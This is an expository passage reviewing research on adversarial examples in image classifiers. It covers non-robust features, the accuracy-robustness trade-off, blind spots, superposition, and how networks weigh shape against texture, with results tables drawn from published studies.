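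Adversarial training changes deep networks in similar ways. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce one network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network's filters came to respond to smaller, more clearly defined parts of the picture. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or more. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes.

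*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also finds that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, and suggests two reasons. An attacker can flip these features, which raises the loss. They also interfere more with the other features that share the network's limited number of dimensions.

### The cost in accuracy

If weak features help on ordinary pictures, a network that stops using them should make more mistakes on those pictures. Tsipras and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each row of the table gives the results for a different limit on how far the attacker could change each pixel value, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

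| Limit per pixel value | Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Training on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered pictures didn't remove the trade-off. At a limit of 8/255, it raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.9% to 37.6%. A more recent method, TRADES, makes the balance adjustable. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) explains that the TRADES loss has one term for errors on unaltered pictures and another for how much the network's output changes under attack. The developer adjusts the balance by choosing how much weight to give the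 second term.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples, probably because the altered digits served as extra data. The benefit shrank as they added more real examples, and with the full training set and a strong enough attack, adversarial training lowered accuracy.

Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, though larger networks and better methods have made the loss smaller. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models, of the same or a similar design where possible. The adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate for ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was right 93.6% of the time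 on unaltered pictures and 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary model was right on 99.5% of unaltered pictures.

These averages hide gains on some pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network got 76.2% of them right, and the adversarially trained network got 63.9%. The adversarially trained network got 15.9% of the pictures wrong that the ordinary one got right, but it also got 3.6% right that the ordinary one got wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features caused many of the ordinary network's mistakes in that 3.6%, even without an attack. But any two networks will disagree about some pictures, so non-robust features may not explain all of them.

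### Whether a network could be both accurate and robust

The linear argument doesn't prove that deep networks must be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units, unlike a weighted sum, can in principle give a constant answer near every training picture and still give different answers to different pictures. The first theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to nonlinear networks too, but only for data like theirs, in which an attacker can make one class's weak features look exactly like the other's.

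In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real photographs aren't like this. They found that even the two closest CIFAR-10 training pictures from different categories differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 0.031, so an altered picture is still much closer to its original than to any training picture from another category.

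They prove that when classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible picture is both accurate and robust. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the data. But their classifier requires every picture that could belong to each class, and nobody has such a collection, so the proof doesn't show that a network could learn a classifier this good from the available photographs.

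Human vision also suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people recognize most objects accurately and don't notice changes like the one to the panda. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features and would lose it if trained not to use them.

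People aren't perfectly robust either. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255. Three members of the team then tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled it. Their average accuracy would have been about 90%, assuming they labelled the other 7,371 correctly. The attack had turned some pictures into convincing images of something else, so their original labels no longer fitted. The study was small, and the panda's alteration was far too faint to have this effect.

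Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, accept that human vision shows accurate and robust classifiers are possible, but prove that one can be extremely hard to learn. In their artificial data, one tiny feature always matches the label. The other features are large and together also determine the label, but by an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each combination separately.

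With 1,000 training examples, their construction has 16 large features, which can form 65,536 combinations. A learner can get every unaltered example right by using the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature. A classifier that knew the whole rule for the large features would still be right every time, but the training examples cover at most 1.5% of the combinations. The learner can only guess the rest, so its accuracy under attack averages below 51%.

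## What adversarial examples reveal about the features a network uses

The fourth premise of the panda argument, that the perturbation leaves the panda's shape intact, is true of the picture. But GoogLeNet computes its answer from the activity in its last layers, and a change too faint to see can alter that activity a lot.

Suppose a perturbation changes the contrast along the panda's outline by 1%, and each layer doubles the change relative to the rest of the activity. After seven layers the change is 128 times as large, which makes it larger than the original signal. Real layers amplify some changes more than others, but an attacker looks for the one that grows the most.

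In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) measured how far attacks can disturb individual layers. They divided the largest change an attacker could make to a layer's activity by the typical difference in that activity between two unrelated photographs. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the first few layers were almost as stable as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the later layers were not. The early layers of these two networks therefore probably still represent an attacked animal's outline more or less correctly, though this is an inference, because the measurement covered all of a layer's activity and not shape in particular.

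So the fourth premise is true of the picture and perhaps of the early layers, but it can easily be false of the layers that determine the answer.

### Fragile features and important features

The panda example doesn't establish that GoogLeNet ranks texture above shape. Two small models show why. Both use a shape reading S and a texture reading T, each +1 for a panda and −1 for a gibbon.

An invisible change to an image can fool a model that uses only shape but not one that gives texture more weight. The first model computes 2S, where S is its shape reading, and an attacker can move S by 1.5. A panda's S then falls from 1 to −0.5, and the model answers "gibbon". The second model computes S + 2T, where T is its texture reading, but an attacker can move each reading by only 0.1. A panda's score falls from 3 to 2.7, and the model still answers "panda".

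How fragile a feature is and how important it is are therefore separate questions. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness by adding an attacker to their formula for usefulness:

E[min y · f(x + δ)]

The minimum is over every change δ the attacker may make to the picture. If shape has a usefulness of 0.8 and the attacker can move its reading by 1.5, the result is −0.7, so shape is useful but non-robust. If a texture feature has a usefulness of 0.6 and the attacker can move its reading by at most 0.1, the result is still 0.5, so that feature is robust. The definition therefore does not imply that shape is robust or that texture is non-robust.

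### Training on robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features in the data make networks fragile. They tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 in which only robust features predicted the label:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, so that it relied mainly on robust features.
2. For each training picture, say of a frog, they recorded the activity in the layer just before the final scores.
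3. They took another training picture at random, say of a truck, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same activity as the frog.
4. They labelled the result "frog" and added it to the new training set.

Because the starting picture is chosen at random, the truck's other features have no connection with the label "frog", so a new network can't learn anything useful from them.

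They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The attacks in the table limit the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A total of 0.5, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, changes each number by a little over two steps on a 255-step scale.

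| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures built from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that ordinary training can produce a partly robust network if the images are suitable. The usual network's fragility therefore comes partly from the images in CIFAR-10.

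But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the difference grows as attacks get stronger. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network got 61.6% right and the new one got only 2.0%.

To find out why, they repeated the procedure with the new network as the source. The resulting pictures mostly resembled their random starting pictures, as the control pictures do. The network seemed to have learned fragile features again, even though its training set was designed to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset doesn't fully determine which features a network will use, because that also depends on how the network processes the picture.

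### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which most of the labels look wrong to people. For example, they changed a picture of a cat slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a deer, then labelled it "deer". The total change was at most 0.5, so people still see a cat. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

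In one version they chose each new label at random. In another they changed each label to the next one on the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all deer were labelled "dog". They also ran the experiment on part of ImageNet, with its categories combined into nine groups such as dogs, birds and primates.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
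| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels moved to the next category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the network had never seen a picture of a deer with the label "deer", yet it labelled many real deer correctly. It must have learned from something that the tiny changes to the cats share with ordinary photographs of deer.

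The result from the random version has another possible explanation. An attack towards "deer" might make a picture slightly more deer-like in ways that people could recognize if the change were larger. The visible features would then correlate weakly with the new labels, and a network could learn from that correlation. Gabriel Goh, who commented on the original paper, showed that such leakage occurs.

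Moving every category to the next one deals with this problem. Visible deer features then always come with the label "dog", so a network that learned from them would label real deer "dog". Any correct answers must come from features the attack could reverse.

The experiment therefore shows that fragile features are diagnostic in ordinary photographs, and that the attacked network was sensitive to them. It also helps explain why an attack made for one network often works on another. Two networks trained separately on similar photographs can learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

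Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of these fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To check this, they trained networks on pictures with labels that looked wrong, then tested them on pictures built to contain only robust features. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

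On the nine ImageNet groups, a network trained with systematically changed labels got 22% to 24% right, compared with about 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network got 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% for guessing. The evidence for an overlap is therefore modest, and the test pictures may also have contained some fragile features, as Crawford and colleagues found in their own version. If the overlap is real, a fragile feature could well detect local shape, and it would be a mistake to call all fragile features "texture".

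### Attacks that exploit nothing in the data

Adversarial examples don't have to use predictive features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that avoids such features. The usual method takes many small steps that each lower the loss for a chosen wrong label. Nakkiran added a second goal of keeping the altered picture correctly classified by ten other networks, trained separately on the same data. Changing a feature that all the networks have learned would tend to make the other ten fail too, so the search has to find weaknesses specific to one network.

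Nakkiran tested both attacks on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, then repeated the experiment that shifts each category to the next.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the altered pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The new attack fooled its target network almost every time, but a second network trained on the altered pictures did not learn to classify unaltered ones correctly. It learned the visible features, and because altered pictures of deer had the label "dog", it labelled real deer "dog" too. Its accuracy therefore fell below the 10% expected from guessing.

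Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task with no fragile features to exploit. The pictures were squares, either all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. Overall brightness is a robust feature here, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 90% of the distance from mid-grey to white. But when Nakkiran trained ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 1% of that distance was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping training early gave a robust network.

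This example seriously weakens the inference from the panda, because the squares have no shape or texture for the network to rank wrongly, and the only useful feature is obvious. The network became fragile because it bent the boundary between its two answers to fit individual mislabelled squares.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that adversarial examples can be bugs and that they had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that removing the bugs won't be enough, because attacks can also exploit features that help on ordinary pictures. They pointed out that Nakkiran's results fit the link they had found between attacks that work on several networks and altered pictures that networks can learn from. They also agreed that the dataset isn't the only cause. On the squares, ordinary networks become fragile only if they overfit or some labels are wrong.

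### How common each kind is

If both kinds exist, the next thing to find out is which kind a given attack has produced. Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

(change in the copies' average output) / (typical difference between the two categories)

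The numerator is the distance between the copies' probabilities for the original picture and for the altered one. The denominator is the average of the same distance between ordinary pictures of the original category and of the wrong one. A score near 1 means that the copies respond as if the picture had changed category, which suggests that the attack used features of the data. A score near zero suggests a weakness specific to the one network.

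They checked the idea by flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring the altered pictures, as they had done with ordinary pictures during training. Pictures altered by a standard attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those altered by Nakkiran's kind of attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. A blind spot seems to be a very small region, so even a slight change can move a picture out of it.

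The mixture depends strongly on how much the attacker may change. These are the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, counting a score below 0.10 as a blind spot:

| Limit per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Blind spots among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Small changes are often enough to reach a blind spot, while larger ones mostly alter features of the data. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum. With a stricter cut-off of 0.01, the share at 1/255 is 23.1%.

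The panda's perturbation was about one step in 255, so by this table it could easily have exploited a blind spot. The comparison is loose, though, because a GoogLeNet picture has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same small step can add up to much more. Testing whether the perturbation exploited a blind spot would require showing the altered panda to several separately trained copies of GoogLeNet and checking whether they also stopped classifying it as a panda.

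The two weaknesses also respond differently to changes in training. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a limit of 1/255, it reduced the share of blind spots from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1%. But the change needed to manipulate features of the data stayed the same, at an average of 0.013 per pixel value. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051 and also protected against blind spots.

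### Interference between crowded features

Two recent papers offer a third explanation, based on superposition. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. The network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "gibbon" by 1, even if none of the 200 has anything to do with gibbons.

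In ordinary pictures only a few features are active at a time, so this interference stays small. But an attacker can activate many features in a combination that never occurs in photographs.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) first tested this on an artificial task. Each number in an input was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, so the correct answer was always known, even after an attack. The network had to represent the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

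They predicted the best attack from the overlaps between directions. The attacks found by an ordinary search had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the layer had one dimension for each class, the directions no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Superposition could also explain why attacks carry over between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights packed their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, attacks carried over 98% of the time.

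The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores, then tested whether the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. For instance, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". When the layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

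Networks can also pack their features into a few dimensions when many more are available. In transformers with 384 dimensions, strengthening a common training penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and were generally easier to attack. Adversarially trained networks stored fewer features, with about half as much interference.

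In ResNet-18, the researchers couldn't control superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. But *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, discussed earlier, gives reasons why adversarially trained networks would drop fragile features, and having fewer features to represent would reduce superposition. Less superposition could therefore be a result of robustness as well as a cause.

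Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in ordinary and attacked pictures. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary picture activated 126 features on average. A many-step attack raised this to 351, but the fast gradient sign method, which produced the altered panda picture, raised it only to 128. This small increase gives little evidence that the panda's perturbation worked by activating many unrelated features.

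The three explanations differ mainly in what the attacker changes:

| Explanation | What the attack changes | Does it predict the label in ordinary pictures? | Does the attack fool other networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | fragile features of the data | yes | often |
| Bugs | the input's position near a blind spot of one network | no | rarely |
| Superposition | features that overlap with the wrong class inside the network | not necessarily | if they pack their features similarly |

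The two accounts are compatible, and Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. But their account changes what "fragile" means. The same feature could be robust in a network where it has its own direction and fragile in one where it shares a direction with other features. A panda's outline could therefore be an excellent feature in the data that GoogLeNet stores badly.

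### Robust training and shape

None of these experiments separates shape from texture, but others have compared how ordinary and adversarially trained networks use them. One such comparison, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen's *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), included GoogLeNet. Its attacks had a total limit of 3, or about two steps in 255 for each pixel value if spread evenly.

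| Test | GoogLeNet, ordinary | GoogLeNet, adversarial | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 69.8% | 43.6% | 76.1% | 57.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.1% | 31.2% | 0.4% | 36.1% |
| Shape-bias score | 25.1% | 65.6% | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 10.2% | 24.1% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy on scrambled pictures | 49.7% | 31.2% | 58.0% | 34.5% |

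For the last two rows, Chen and colleagues used only pictures that both versions of a network had originally classified correctly. They made the scrambled pictures by cutting photographs into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 pieces and rearranging them, which damages the overall shape but keeps most of the texture.

The shape-bias score alone is weak evidence. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* points out, a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%, so the score can rise just because a network has become worse at texture. Accuracy on silhouettes more than doubled in both networks, which helps rule out this explanation. Adversarial training seems to have increased the use of shape as well as reducing the use of texture.

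The lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks doesn't explain their shift away from texture either. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the textures in a set of small ImageNet pictures. An ordinary ResNet-18 still recognized 7.3% of those it had originally got right, and adversarially trained versions recognized 15% to 21%. As a control, the researchers undertrained an ordinary network to about the same accuracy on normal pictures as the adversarially trained ones, and it recognized only 7.2%.

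Chen and colleagues found that individual units in the robust networks had become simpler. Many had switched from detecting objects to detecting colours and textures, and their filters were smoother, which blocks fine noise. A network can therefore be biased towards shape in its answers without each of its units being biased towards shape.

The relationship is much weaker in the other direction, from relying on shape to resisting attacks. Robert Geirhos, a vision researcher then at the University of Tübingen, trained a ResNet-50 to rely on shape by randomly replacing the textures in its training pictures. Attacks still fooled it, and he told The Register in *Object-recognition AI* that "a shape bias is not a solution to adversarial examples". Such training may help a little, though. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and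 retextured pictures withstood attacks better than one trained only on ordinary ones.

Retexturing can make a network more robust, but a stronger preference for shape may not be the reason. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) examined everyday damage to pictures rather than deliberate attacks. It concluded that retexturing helped because it made the training pictures more varied, and that the stronger preference for shape was mostly an unrelated by-product.

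The asymmetry makes sense if a feature's fragility is separate from its ranking. Adversarial training penalizes every feature that a small change can reverse. Replacing textures makes certain texture features useless, but the network can still use a fragile shape detector.

Adversarial training is also far from a complete solution. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison misclassified about a quarter of attacked pictures. Protection also weakens when the changes are larger than those used in training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues studied was right 61.6% of the time with changes of size 8/255, but only 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255.

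### When the object changes and the answer doesn't

A network can also fail by keeping the same label after a change that matters. The scrambled pictures are a mild example. They had lost their overall shape, but the ordinary ResNet-50 still gave 58.0% of them the same label as before. This isn't clearly a mistake, because a picture of a panda cut into four pieces still shows recognizable parts of a panda.

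Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced more extreme cases in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They used a reversible network, which let them recover a picture exactly from the network's final activity. They split this activity into the class scores and the rest, combined the scores from one picture with the rest from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first.

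Someone could replace a panda with a completely different object without changing such a network's prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues trace this partly to the usual training loss, which does little to make a network use more features once a few are enough to predict the label. The same problem appeared in the simplicity-bias experiments, where networks did not use perfectly reliable features.

These cases are more direct evidence about shape than the panda is. If a picture's outline changes completely and the scores stay the same, shape didn't affect that answer, at least not on its own. The panda's outline never changed, so its new label doesn't show how much the network would have responded to a different outline.

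Adversarial training could make this failure worse. It trains a network to keep the same answer under every change up to a set size, and if that size is large enough, some of those changes turn one object into another.

### Whether people respond to the same images

If adversarial changes use real features of photographs, people might respond to them too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with changes designed to fool ten networks at once. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, far more than for the panda, and showed each picture for about a fifteenth of a second. People then chose between two categories. When neither was correct, they chose the attack's target somewhat more often than they would have otherwise.

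This suggests that some adversarial changes contain information that human vision also uses. But the effect was small, the changes were large enough to see, and people had very little time to look at the images. The result doesn't mean that anyone would mistake the altered panda for a gibbon.

Other studies use pictures that look like abstract patterns or noise but that a network confidently labels as objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which label the network had chosen. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed those data and ran five further experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, and it varied with the pictures and with the labels that people could choose from. They found no agreement for pictures made by some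 well-known methods.

### Which features prevail when they conflict

A successful attack shows that a network is sensitive to a fragile feature, but not how much the network relies on that feature in ordinary pictures or whether the feature is part of the texture. The experiment that moved every label to the next category comes closer to testing which features matter more to the network, because it sets fragile features against visible ones.

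A network trained on those pictures has two ways to classify a real deer. Its fragile features point to "deer", and its visible features point to "dog". Engstrom and colleagues report that their networks followed the fragile features more often. Nakkiran's repetition of the experiment with the usual attack gave mixed results:

| Attack used to make the training pictures | Answers that follow fragile features | Answers that follow visible features |
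|---|---|---|
| Up to 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Total change of up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |

So even the ranking of visible and fragile features depended on how the attacker made the training pictures. Both kinds matched every label in training, so neither predicted the labels better there, and the attack may have made the fragile features stronger than they are in ordinary photographs. A deer's visible features include both its coat and its outline, so even a consistent result wouldn't establish whether shape outranks texture.

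## What networks do when shape and texture conflict or one is removed

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture almost always indicate the same category. To compare the two directly, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a computer to make 1,280 pictures in which they conflict. One has the shape of a cat and the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50's top three labels were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

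The study led many researchers to conclude that image classifiers rank texture above shape. Later work has challenged this conclusion by testing newer networks and by questioning the images used in the study.

### How cue-conflict images work

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, cat, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so each network could recognize the objects and textures before the researchers combined them.

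A technique called style transfer then merged an object with a texture. It runs both pictures through a trained network. From the object photograph it records which features are active at each position. From the texture picture it records only how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together:

G(i, j) = Σ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

Here Fᵢ(p) is the activity of feature i at position p, and the sum covers all positions. Rearranging the positions doesn't change G, so G describes the surface but not where anything is. To make a cue-conflict image, the program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout resembles the object's and its values of G resemble the texture's.

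To score a network, the researchers grouped its 1,000 ImageNet categories into the 16, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". The shape-bias score is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It excludes the 80 of the 1,280 pictures in which the shape and texture came from the same category.

People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

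| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet, the network in the panda demonstration, classified images by texture more than twice as often as by shape. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognize.

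### Training on repainted photographs

The preference for texture could come from the design of the networks or from the photographs they were trained on. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Training on the resulting pictures, the Stylized ImageNet set mentioned earlier, raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from about 22% to 81%, so the same design can learn either preference.

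Tests with BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, confirmed that the repainting had removed most of the local clues. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of repainted ones. The top-five accuracy of ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Training on repainted pictures also carried over to ordinary photographs far better than the reverse. Given five guesses per picture, the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures got 82.6% of ordinary ones right, while the one trained on ordinary pictures got 16.4% of repainted ones right. But ignoring texture made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. With one guess, it got 60.2% of them right, against 76.1% for the standard network.

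Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures, then briefly on ordinary ones again, gave 76.7% accuracy, slightly better than standard training. It also improved a system for locating objects in photographs, from 70.7 to 75.1 on a 100-point measure. A lasting tendency to choose shape when shape and texture conflict doesn't explain these gains. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, reports a shape-bias score of only 22.9% for this version of the network, almost the same as after ordinary training.

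### Outlines and parts

The "shape" in a cue-conflict image includes both the whole outline and the parts, so a network could use either to give the shape answer. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

They began with a simpler conflict, filling the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surface of something else, such as a camel with zebra stripes, on a white background. They then checked whether VGG-19, a 19-layer network, gave a higher probability to the shape's label or the texture's. The shape's label got the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

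To explain this difference, Baker and colleagues suggest that animals change their outline as they move, while their coats stay much the same, and that sofas come in any fabric. If so, the network had learned which cue was more reliable for each kind of object, as expected from the second premise of the panda argument. But the evidence is thin, because VGG-19 usually recognized neither the shape nor the texture. Its top answer matched the shape for five of the 40 pictures and the texture for four.

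Plain silhouettes gave better results. VGG-19 had the right label among its five best guesses for 20 of 40 black silhouettes. That number fell to nine when Baker and colleagues turned the same silhouettes red, and to seven with white silhouettes on black, although colour shouldn't matter to a network that relies on the outline.

One experiment used six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognized: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version the researchers moved the parts around, which destroyed the overall shape. In another they kept the overall shape but cut small sawteeth into the edge.

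| | People, after one second | VGG-19, five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% recognized | 5 of 6 |
| Sawtooth edge | 92% recognized | 0 of 6 |

The network's guesses for the sawtooth versions were often poodles or other curly-haired dogs, presumably because the edge looked like curly fur. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks can use local shape but have no access to global shape.

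That conclusion is too strong for a test of six silhouettes. The correct label's probability was on average 2.26 times as high before the rearrangement as after it, so the arrangement had some effect. The sawtooth edge removed the helpful local features but also added a misleading one, which might have caused errors even in a network that used global shape.

Cutting up a picture has another problem, as Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) point out in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*. It damages the parts as well as their arrangement, and adds sharp edges. They therefore scrambled a network's features instead of its pixels. They trained a network whose units responded only to small patches, froze it, and passed its features to a second network that could use their arrangement. In some versions, they shuffled the features' positions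 before passing them on.

The second network helped a lot with line drawings when the patches were small, but only a little with ImageNet and a set of animal photographs. Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can learn fairly long-range spatial relations, but that the extent depends on the pictures, and even on the category within ImageNet. The networks learned arrangements of middle-sized parts rather than whole outlines. This fits the BagNet results, because when small patches are nearly enough to classify the training photographs, learning larger arrangements would improve a network's accuracy only slightly.

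### Scores of later networks

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) reports shape-bias scores for 624 networks trained on ImageNet, including many vision transformers. The scores ranged from about 10% to 60%. More accurate networks tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.45, so accuracy accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The most accurate network, EfficientNet-L2, is very large and also had the highest score, just over 60%, although nobody had trained it to prefer shape.

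The relation between accuracy and shape bias varied between network designs. In the ResNeXt family, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.78. Standard vision transformers showed no clear relation. A more accurate network is therefore more likely to classify by shape, but not certain to.

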